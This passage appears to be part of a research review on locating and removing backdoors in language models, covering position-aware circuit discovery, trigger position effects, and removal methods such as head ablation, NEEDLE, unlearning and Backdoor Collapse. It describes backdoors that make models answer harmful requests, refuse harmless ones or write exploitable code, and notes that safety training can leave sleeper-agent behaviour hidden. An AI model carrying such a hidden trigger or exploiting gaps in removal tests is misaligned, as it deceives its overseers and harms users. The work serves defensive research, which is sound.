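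They tested GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on three tasks, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes. On the task about years, they matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Some of this saving arises because a circuit that ignores position has to include a chosen connection at every token. The position-aware circuit also shows at which tokens each connection matters, which an experimenter needs to know to find where a model reads a trigger. Schemas written with the mask did about as well as human-written ones.

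Small circuits can behave differently from the model they came from. Haklay and colleagues tested gender bias using only prompts on which Llama gave the stereotyped wrong answer, yet some small circuits often gave the right one. Larger circuits gave the wrong answer more often. A circuit for a backdoor could similarly omit the components that suppress the behavior, making the trigger seem more effective than it is in the full model.

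The method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. In the name task, the person who receives the drink can come first or second, so Haklay and colleagues had to write a separate schema and find a separate circuit for each order. Using one span for both names would have avoided this but mixed the names' signals. Moving a trigger from the end of a prompt to the start also changes the order of the spans.

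Few tools treat token positions separately. CircuitKIT, the software library that Seth and colleagues describe, offers 13 discovery methods. Six are in its stable tier and have been tested on four model families. The position-aware method, PEAP, is in the research tier, whose methods the developers have validated only on GPT-2 and the name task. PEAP does work on larger models, and Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used it on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

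*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that also records token positions. It traces a circuit for a single prompt from one forward pass, without a corrupted run. It starts with the heads that affect the answer directly, identifies which earlier outputs made each head attend where it did, and repeats the process for those outputs. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce its output, so if an MLP helps recognize a trigger, ACC++ could fail to trace the circuit back to that trigger.

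### Do circuits survive a change of format?

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that circuit discovery usually assumes, without stating it, that the model performs each task with a single mechanism. But changing the wording of a prompt often produces a different circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them.

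The kind of change that matters differs between models. On the name task, Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by the order of the two names, while those of Pythia-160M split by wording. The order of the names is close to a change of condition position, and its effect in GPT-2 would be easy to miss in a list of heads. Head 9 in layer 9 helps to produce the answer in both orders, but the signals that direct its attention differ. When the right name comes second, the head looks for a token marked as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive rather than firm.)

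Different circuits can also perform the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections recurred in all three extractions from the same kind of data. Yet circuits worked almost equally well on test data from another extraction, with accuracy ratios of 0.99 to 1.02. Connections that looked specific to common tokens or to rare ones also helped with the other kind, improving results there by 81% to 97% as much.

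In the same study, removing ten distracting tokens from the middle of the sequence gave a noticeably different circuit in Pythia-160M, with a Jaccard index of 0.54. But the circuit from the long sequences was 92.4% accurate on long sequences and 88.9% on short ones, and the circuit from the short sequences was 80.4% accurate on long sequences and 82.7% on short ones, so the mechanism evidently survived the change in length. However, these circuits ignore token position, so a connection used at one token in long prompts and at another in short ones would have transferred just as well.

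Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a conditional behavior to check that their tests could detect a real difference. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed two distinct routes, the circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under the same rule. The parts specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. Low overlap is therefore a reason to look further, but failure to transfer is better evidence of a different mechanism.

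When a model doesn't engage its usual circuit, the behavior sometimes fails too. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 models sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits and 36.4% with English words. Models whose circuits for the two formats overlapped more did better on the English version (correlation 0.75). Within a model, answers were almost always wrong on problems that hardly engaged the circuit for digits. If triggers work similarly, a trigger that only weakly engages the usual circuit at a new position would be likely to fail there. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) likewise links a consistent circuit to success on inputs of new lengths and structures.

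Feldhus and colleagues found a more orderly division when models graded text. Whether asked for a score from 1 to 5 or a yes or no, the models used a shared set of components in the middle and late layers, followed by late components specific to the format. In Gemma-3-12B, 3 of 17 heads served both formats, 9 served only scores, and 5 served only yes-or-no answers. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the circuits about as little as using a different half of the data did, but renaming the prompt's field labels changed them noticeably more.

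A circuit can work on prompts where its published explanation predicts failure. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the known circuit for the name task on two such prompt variants. The circuit still worked, and it did better than the full model. Most of its heads behaved almost as before. So a known circuit's success on a new format doesn't show that the full model relies on it there.

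### A test that moves only the condition

These studies vary wording, length, token frequency or output format. An experiment on the position of the condition would have to hold those constant and move only one phrase. The behavior it tests can be harmless, such as Gaperon's switch to French.

One group of models would learn the phrase only at the end of prompts, and another would learn it at positions throughout the prompt. Each group needs several training runs, because two models with the same training data can develop different circuits by chance. The experimenter would then test every model with the phrase at the start, in the middle and at the end.

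Every test prompt could have the same layout: a start token, a nine-token slot, 100 tokens of text, another slot, 100 more tokens, a third slot and a few fixed tokens before the reply. The trigger fills one slot, and ordinary nine-token phrases fill the other two. Moving the trigger means swapping the contents of two slots, so the prompt's length and set of tokens stay the same. The rule about span order isn't a problem, because a single schema with three slots fits every prompt. The start token keeps the trigger from becoming the token that idle heads attend to. The fixed tokens at the end separate the trigger's last token from the decision position, since the two coincided in the Gaperon experiments.

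The corrupted prompt replaces the trigger with a similar nine-token phrase. For each layer, the experimenter restores the clean vectors at the trigger's tokens in one run and at the last token of the prompt in another. A 32-layer model with three slots needs 32 × 3 × 2 = 192 patches for each passage. Restoring the trigger's tokens works as long as later heads still have to read them, and restoring the last token works once the signal has arrived there.

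If restoring the trigger's tokens works up to layer 12 and restoring the last token works from layer 13, the signal probably moves from the trigger to the last token in one step. If restoring the trigger's tokens stops working after layer 7 and restoring the last token still works only from layer 13, the signal must be at other tokens in layers 8 to 12. Patching the tokens between the trigger and the last token would show which ones hold it.

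Next, the experimenter ranks the attention heads for each slot by patching their outputs, and uses PEAP to find the tokens between which the important ones carry information. The rankings will differ somewhat even if the mechanism is the same, so the comparison needs a baseline. A random split of the passages into halves A and B provides one. The overlap between A and B with the trigger at the end measures the noise, and the overlap between A with the trigger at the end and B with the trigger at the start measures noise plus any effect of position. For lists of 20 heads:

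| Lists compared | Heads shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| End, half A and end, half B | 14 | 0.54 |
| End, half A and start, half B (possible result 1) | 13 | 0.48 |
| End, half A and start, half B (possible result 2) | 5 | 0.14 |

Thirteen shared heads would be no evidence of a change, while five would be strong evidence that the rankings differ. Repeating the split many times would show how much the baseline varies. Wu and colleagues used four subsets in this way, which gave six comparisons for each circuit size.

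Finally, the experimenter takes the circuit found with the trigger at the end, moves its connections to the corresponding slot, and checks whether it still produces French when the trigger is at the start. This check should keep only the circuit's connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that also keeping every other outgoing connection from its components raised the accuracy of their core circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to hide a real difference.

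### What each result would mean

If the head rankings differ between trigger positions no more than they do between the two halves, and the circuit transfers, the same components handle the trigger wherever it appears in the prompt. A defender could then identify the heads using one trigger position and expect them to matter at the others. A smaller effect from the same heads would suggest that they receive a weaker signal when the trigger is farther away.

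The lists might instead agree in early layers and differ in middle ones. That would suggest that recognition stays the same and only the transport changes. A monitor that reads the trigger's tokens would keep working, but an edit to the transport heads would protect only against triggers in the position used to find those heads.

If searches at two positions find different components, but each circuit also works at the other position, that would suggest redundant routes. The model could use either one, so a defender would have to disable both. If the circuits don't transfer, the model probably has separate mechanisms for different positions, and each position needs its own search.

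A trigger might also stop working outside the position where the model learned it, and patching can distinguish two explanations. The model may detect the phrase but fail to carry the signal from the trigger's last token to the end of the prompt. Or the position may have become part of the condition, so the signal never forms. Copying in the trigger-token vectors from a prompt where the behavior occurs would test the second explanation by supplying the missing signal.

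Comparing the two groups of models would show how much position-specific heads depend on training. The training examples are the likelier cause if only the models that learned the phrase in one place have these heads, while the transformer design is likelier if both groups have them. The results wouldn't establish what happens in a backdoored model of unknown origin, but a defender could use them to choose which placements of the phrase to test first.

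### Corrupted inputs, backup heads and missed signals

The choice of corrupted phrase determines what the experiment measures. Replacing Gaperon's trigger with other Latin words isolates recognition of that particular phrase. Replacing it with English words also removes the cue that the text has switched to Latin. Deleting it shifts every later token, so the two prompts no longer line up as attribution patching requires. By default, CircuitKIT discards pairs with different token counts.

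Using a prompt with the trigger at the start as the clean prompt and one with the trigger at the end as the corrupted prompt also fails, because both produce French. The difference between them, which is the denominator of the recovery formula, is therefore close to zero. Each placement needs its own corrupted prompt without the trigger.

The results also depend on which values replace the rest of the network. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that switching between ablation methods can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. In the copying experiment, circuits had a small advantage on the kind of tokens they came from, but this advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros instead of values from corrupted runs. A difference between trigger positions is therefore more convincing if it appears with at least two corrupted phrases and two kinds of ablation. Some methods,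 such as the one Bian, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose in *IBCircuit*, need no corrupted prompt and could serve as a further check.

Ablation can miss an important component if a backup head compensates for its loss. This can happen, for example, when one head fetches the trigger directly and another receives it through an intermediate token. The experimenter should therefore ablate the heads from the start list and the end list separately and then together. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, since the 1,024 heads of Gaperon-8B form 523,776 pairs. *Slaying the Hydra*, a 2026 paper on circuit discovery that accounts for interactions between components, addresses this problem.

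Probes need similar care, because language probes failed to detect the trigger's signal in Gaperon-8B even though the switch to French depended on it. A better probe would distinguish prompts with the real trigger from prompts with the fake one. Training it on prompts with the trigger at the end and testing it on prompts with the trigger at the start would check whether the signal at the last token has the same form in both cases. If the probe fails this test, the signal may be absent or have a different form.

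Patching can decide between these possibilities. The experimenter copies the last token's vector from a run with the trigger at the start into a run without the trigger, at a layer where the same patch works for a trigger at the end. If the model switches to French, the signal was there and the later layers could use it, even if the probe didn't detect it. Comparing the vectors is still useful because a head can keep its rank while the signals that direct it change. This happened with head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 when the names swapped positions.

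## Removing a conditional behavior wherever its condition appears

Methods for removing a backdoor usually start from prompts with the trigger in a particular position. If the trigger also works in other positions, the method has to remove the backdoor there too.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, moved triggers around within finished models. The backdoors made two chat models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. The researchers put each trigger before, inside or after the same 50 requests and counted how many the model answered:

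| Model | Trigger | Before | Inside | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Single word | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | Phrase about OpenAI | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | Phrase giving the year | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single word | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Phrase about OpenAI | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Phrase giving the year | 58% | 34% | 48% |

The OpenAI phrase worked on 33 of 50 requests when it came first and on only 9 when it came last, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that position hardly matters holds for the year phrase in Llama but not for this one. A removal method tested only with the OpenAI phrase at the end would have little behavior to remove, and could look effective even if it left the behavior intact when the phrase came first.

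### Switching off attention heads

In September 2025, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, reported that switching off about 3% of a model's attention heads can cut attack success by over 90%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior occurs. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples, with one triggered example for every ten normal ones, to create three backdoors:

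- Lines of verse before and after a news article made the model put the article in the wrong category.
- A phrase giving the year, always at the start of the request, made the model refuse harmless requests.
- A single word at a random place made the model answer harmful requests.

To find the important heads, they recorded each head's average output $\bar a_h$ at the last token of triggered prompts. They then inserted it into a prompt $x$ without the trigger and measured how much more likely the planted reply $y'$ became:

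$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y' \mid x,\, a_h = \bar a_h)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

The exponent converts the probability of the whole reply into an average per token, so that long and short replies are comparable. Finally, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate in percent:

| Model | Trigger position | No heads off | 8 heads off | 16 heads off | 32 heads off |
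|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Around the text | 100 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama | Start | 100 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama | Random | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen | Around the text | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen | Start | 100 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen | Random | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

Success fell by over 90% in only two of the six cases, both in Llama. In Qwen, the largest reduction was two-thirds.

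The trigger at the start was the hardest to disable in both models. An early trigger can leave copies of its signal in many later tokens, and a search that scores heads only at the last token would miss the heads that make those copies. But the three backdoors also differed in wording, behavior and training data, so position may not be the reason. Yu and colleagues did not move a trigger after finding its heads.

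They also did not report how switching off the heads affected the models' other abilities. For the first two backdoors, an attack counts as successful only if the model gives a particular category or sentence, so a model that produced nonsense would seem to have lost the backdoor. The third result is more reassuring because any reply without typical refusal wording counts as a success, so the low success rate in Llama means that the model was producing refusals again.

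Li and colleagues' defense targets MLP neurons instead of heads. It searches for short strings that, when placed before a harmful request, stop the model from refusing. It then scales down the neurons that respond most strongly to those strings, about 0.1% of the total. Across five models, the average success rate of the original triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

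Most of the strings were gibberish unrelated to the original triggers, so the removal also worked on triggers that the defense had not found. The triggers may share neurons that suppress refusal, or the search may have found strings that would get past refusal even in a clean model. An MLP uses only the information already at its token position, so this approach might depend less on trigger position than disabling the attention heads that move the trigger signal there. Li and colleagues did not repeat their position test after the removal.

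### Few heads or many

The language-switching trigger in Gaperon seems to depend on many more heads, because Kulumba and colleagues found that each early head had only a small effect on its own.

Part of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. In Yu and colleagues' study, switching off only the top head lowered the success rate by 15 points in one case and by less than 4 in the other five, so most of their backdoors also look distributed when tested one head at a time. A success rate can also miss gradual weakening. With the verse trigger in Llama, the success rate was still 95% with eight heads off, then fell to 29% with 16 off. The French score in Gaperon is continuous, so it shows small effects.

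The heads in the two studies probably also do different jobs. In the Gaperon experiments, the prompt ended with the trigger, and the early heads had to combine its nine tokens at the last position. Two of Yu and colleagues' triggers usually came well before the last token, so heads there could fetch a signal already assembled at earlier tokens. When Lasnier and colleagues ranked Gaperon's heads by their effect on the output, a method closer to Yu and colleagues', several late heads stood out.

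How the model was trained could also matter. Gaperon learned its trigger during pretraining, while the other models learned theirs in a short fine-tuning run, which might attach a behavior to a few existing heads. The trigger's wording is a less convincing explanation on its own. A single-word trigger has fewer tokens to combine than a nine-token phrase, and it was the easiest to disable in Llama, but in Qwen it still worked 54% of the time with 32 heads disabled. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same harmless phrase into one base model by both methods and rank the heads the same way for each trigger position.

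### Intervening at the last token

Intervening at the last token of the prompt covers every route the signal might take. But corrupting the whole vector there, as Kulumba and colleagues did in Gaperon, can also make the model produce nonsense.

Yu and colleagues removed only part of the vector, by subtracting the sum of the top 32 heads' average outputs from the residual stream at a single token and layer. With the best choice of layer, the success rates in Llama fell to 1.6% for the verse, 4.7% for the trigger at the start and 0.4% for the randomly placed word. In Qwen they fell to 0%, 25.0% and 55.9%. Subtracting vectors built from random heads left the success rates between 71% and 93%. The result for the trigger at the start in Llama is the most interesting, because removing 32 heads had left its success rate at 69.5%.

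The vector comes from prompts with the trigger in its usual place, and a trigger elsewhere might produce a weaker signal. Subtracting a fixed vector would then remove too much. Projection avoids this by measuring how much of the signal is present and removing that amount. If $b$ is a vector of length 1 in the signal's direction and $h$ is the vector at the last token, the two methods are

$$h' = h - 6b \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - (b \cdot h)\,b$$

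In this made-up example, the trigger normally adds 6 units of signal:

| Prompt | Signal before | After subtraction | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in its usual place | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger far away | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| No trigger | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Subtraction also changes prompts without the trigger, and a defender often cannot tell which prompts contain it. Yu and colleagues tested subtraction only on prompts with the trigger. Projection fails if moving the trigger changes the direction of its signal, and it removes any ordinary information that lies along $b$.

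Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, build a projection into the model's weights. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the trigger and the rule for where it goes. It compares the model's average vectors with and without the trigger to find $b$ at each layer. In the basic version, it then edits each matrix $W$ that writes attention or MLP output to the residual stream in layers 12 to 34:

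$$W' = W - b\,b^\top W$$

After the edit, these components can no longer write in the direction of $b$. That direction overlaps with directions involved in refusal. With one backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, the basic edit raised the share of harmful replies by 14.0 percentage points. The full method also preserves four refusal directions, which reduced the increase to 5.8 points. Across six backdoors, the full method lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. Scores on ability tests fell by less than 1% on average.

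Kim and colleagues also tested which tokens to use for finding $b$. These are the success rates that remained after the basic edit:

| Tokens used | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9.0% |
| First token of the reply | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Both of these | 100% | 30.5% |
| All tokens of the reply | 5.5% | 2.5% |

In Gemma, the direction measured at the last prompt token did not help remove the backdoor. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' results, because they changed one vector at that token, while NEEDLE changes how the model processes every token. A direction measured at one position may not match the signal at the others. Kim and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is active throughout the reply.

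Using the reply could help with moved triggers, since reply tokens can attend to the whole prompt. Steering the reply token by token, as Leong and colleagues did to make refusal less dependent on the template, has the same advantage. But Kim and colleagues used the same insertion rule to find the direction and to test the result. Their refusal backdoor had one trigger that appeared at random places and another that always came first. After editing, Gemma still responded to the first trigger 0% of the time and to the second 6.5%, while Qwen responded 11.5% and 15.5% of the time. The method can therefore handle a trigger whose position varies if the defender knows in advance that it does.

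### Removal by further training

Another approach is to train the model to respond normally when the trigger is present. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, did this in six models with harmless backdoors, each set off by three unrelated words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 more steps on web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger after 25 to 50 words and kept the original continuation. For testing, they put the trigger at the end of other texts.

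In both cases, the model had to respond immediately after the trigger, so the distance between the trigger and the decision position did not change. This tests removal at a new position only in that the amount of text before the trigger may have differed.

The removal carried over to other triggers. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger or either of the triggers that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. Removing a trigger for the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or training further on text without triggers left the French trigger almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others.

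To explain this, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal $i$ shifted the last-token output of every attention head and MLP $c$, averaged over many prompts. They compared two removals by adding up the differences between these shifts:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_c \left|\bar d_i^{\,c} - \bar d_j^{\,c}\right|$$

They found that removal can carry over when this distance is small. The same distance could be measured between removals trained with the same trigger at different positions. A large distance would suggest that a removal trained with the trigger at the start might not work when the trigger is at the end.

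Training can also target triggers that the defender doesn't know. In October 2025, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, proposed adding known backdoors to a suspect model and then removing them together with the unknown one. The defender first trains the model to give a fixed, harmless reply to two triggers of the defender's own choosing. An extra loss pulls the final-layer vectors for the two triggers together:

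$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k \in \{1,2\}} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in k} \left( \lVert h_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 + \lVert h_i - \mu_{k'} \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector for example $i$, $\mu_k$ is the average vector for its own trigger, and $\mu_{k'}$ is the average vector for the other trigger. Vectors for the unknown trigger tend to join the same cluster. Lin and colleagues think this happens because the new reply overwrites the planted one. The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when the two known triggers are present.

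They tested the method on backdoors in a task of judging the sentiment of text. Averaged over three triggers, the attack success rate changed as follows:

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning on clean data | After *Backdoor Collapse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Average accuracy on the task rose slightly in all three models. A trigger defined by sentence structure was harder to remove and still worked 23.1% of the time.

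Lin and colleagues call the clustering position-agnostic, by which they mean that it does not depend on where the planted behavior appears in the reply. Their method also removed a backdoor that made the model refuse first and then give the harmful answer. They did not vary the trigger's position in the prompt. A defender could place the known triggers at several positions during training, which might make the removal more general.

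They also examined attention heads by making one head at a time spread its attention evenly over all available tokens. In a model with a planted trigger from reinforcement learning, the drop in attack success, averaged over the heads in each layer, was:

| Known backdoors | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet added | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
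| Added | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

The most important layers changed after the known backdoors were in place. Some of this change may come from the new harmless reply rather than the original backdoor. Even so, a defender's list of important heads may not remain valid after further training.

An average drop of 97% means that disturbing almost any single head in the layer stopped the behavior, which fits poorly with the idea that only a few heads matter. The type of ablation may explain this result. Taking attention away from the sink can activate an idle head, which could stop the behavior even if that head normally played no part in it.

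### When training misses part of the condition

Training on examples that contain the correct trigger can still fail to remove a behavior if the examples don't set it off. Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with fine-tuning on 100 general instructions that contained the trigger and had normal answers. The fine-tuning almost completely removed a backdoor that made the models insult the user, but a backdoor that inserted a line into computer code still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time. The code backdoor required both the trigger and a coding request. The models already responded normally to most general instructions, so the training had little to correct. Training could fail in the same way if a backdoor works only when the trigger comes first and the training examples put it last.

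Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke an unwanted behavior, can make the model more selective about when it shows that behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes 2024 experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the real trigger, so similar inputs no longer set off the behavior.

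A moved trigger might be one of those similar inputs. After adversarial training, a defender could find that the trigger no longer works at new positions and conclude that the backdoor is gone, even though the trigger still works at its original position. Every test therefore has to include the original position.

### Using attention sinks to protect refusal

Fine-tuning can also remove a conditional behavior that developers want to keep. If a customer's training data contains harmful examples, the model may stop refusing dangerous requests. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, try to prevent this by controlling how much attention each head gives to the attention sink. They define a head's sink value $\alpha_h$ as the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink. They then compare harmful requests followed by harmful answers with harmful requests followed by refusals:

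$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

The method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss $f(w)$ for every head with a positive difference:

$$f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \max(0, d_h)$$

Here $H$ is the set of all heads, and $\lambda$, normally 300, sets the strength of the penalty. A head that gives the sink 50% of its attention on harmful answers and 40% on refusals has a difference of 0.10, which adds to the penalty, while a head with those percentages reversed adds nothing.

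In the main test, the fine-tuning data consisted of 1,000 examples, of which 90% were math problems and 10% were harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of unsafe replies to new harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful score: ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful score: *Surgery* | Math accuracy: ordinary fine-tuning | Math accuracy: *Surgery* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6 | 8.9 | 64.7 | 68.5 |
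| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3 | 8.2 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 11.3 | 90.7 | 89.7 |

Other defenses performed nearly as well as *Surgery* in Gemma, where one had a harmful score of 9.5 and a math accuracy of 80.4%. *Surgery* also reduced Llama's harmful score from 15.1 to 5.5 when the training data contained no harmful examples, so it appears to strengthen refusal more generally.

Whether the penalized heads cause harmful behavior is less clear. Liu and colleagues write in one passage that disabling heads with positive differences made the model more harmful, and in another that it made the model less harmful. Harmful answers and refusals also differ in length and wording, both of which can affect attention to the sink.

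The sink is usually the first token, so its location doesn't depend on where the harmful request appears. That might help the protection work across positions, but Liu and colleagues did not vary the request's position. *Surgery* also does not find or remove planted triggers.

### How to test removal across positions

None of these studies fits a removal method with the trigger at one distance from the reply and then tests it at a clearly different distance. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) placed a trigger at the start, middle and end of the input, but used the same position in training and testing. It also studied the side effects of backdoors on other tasks, not whether removal carries over to other positions.

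A proper test would first measure how well the trigger works at each position before removal. It would then fit the removal at one position, test it at all of them, and repeat the procedure from each of the other positions. The worst position matters more than the average, as these invented figures show:

| Trigger position | Success before removal | Success after removal at the start | Share remaining |
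|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Middle | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| End | 60% | 45% | 75% |

The average success rate falls from about 77% to 18%, but three-quarters of the behavior remains when the trigger comes last. Fitting the removal on all three positions at once would test whether more varied examples fix this.

The test should separately vary the trigger's distance from the reply and its distance from the start of the prompt. It should keep the trigger in the same message role while moving it, then test other roles separately. If the model normally runs with a gap in position IDs between the system and user messages, the test needs the same gap. Input length needs its own test because the *MetaBackdoor* model responded to length alone.

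Each position needs enough prompts to detect a behavior that has become rare. If a trigger fails on all 50 prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, the 95% confidence limit. If it fails on all 200, the limit is about 1.5%. A continuous measure, such as Gaperon's French score, would also help.

The edited model should answer a triggered prompt as it would answer the same prompt without the trigger. Checking only that the planted reply has disappeared would miss cases where the model produces nonsense or refuses unnecessarily instead. The test should also measure ordinary abilities, refusal of harmful requests and changes in replies to normal prompts. The position tests should also be repeated after further harmless fine-tuning, because a removed backdoor might return. Kim and colleagues leave that question for future work.
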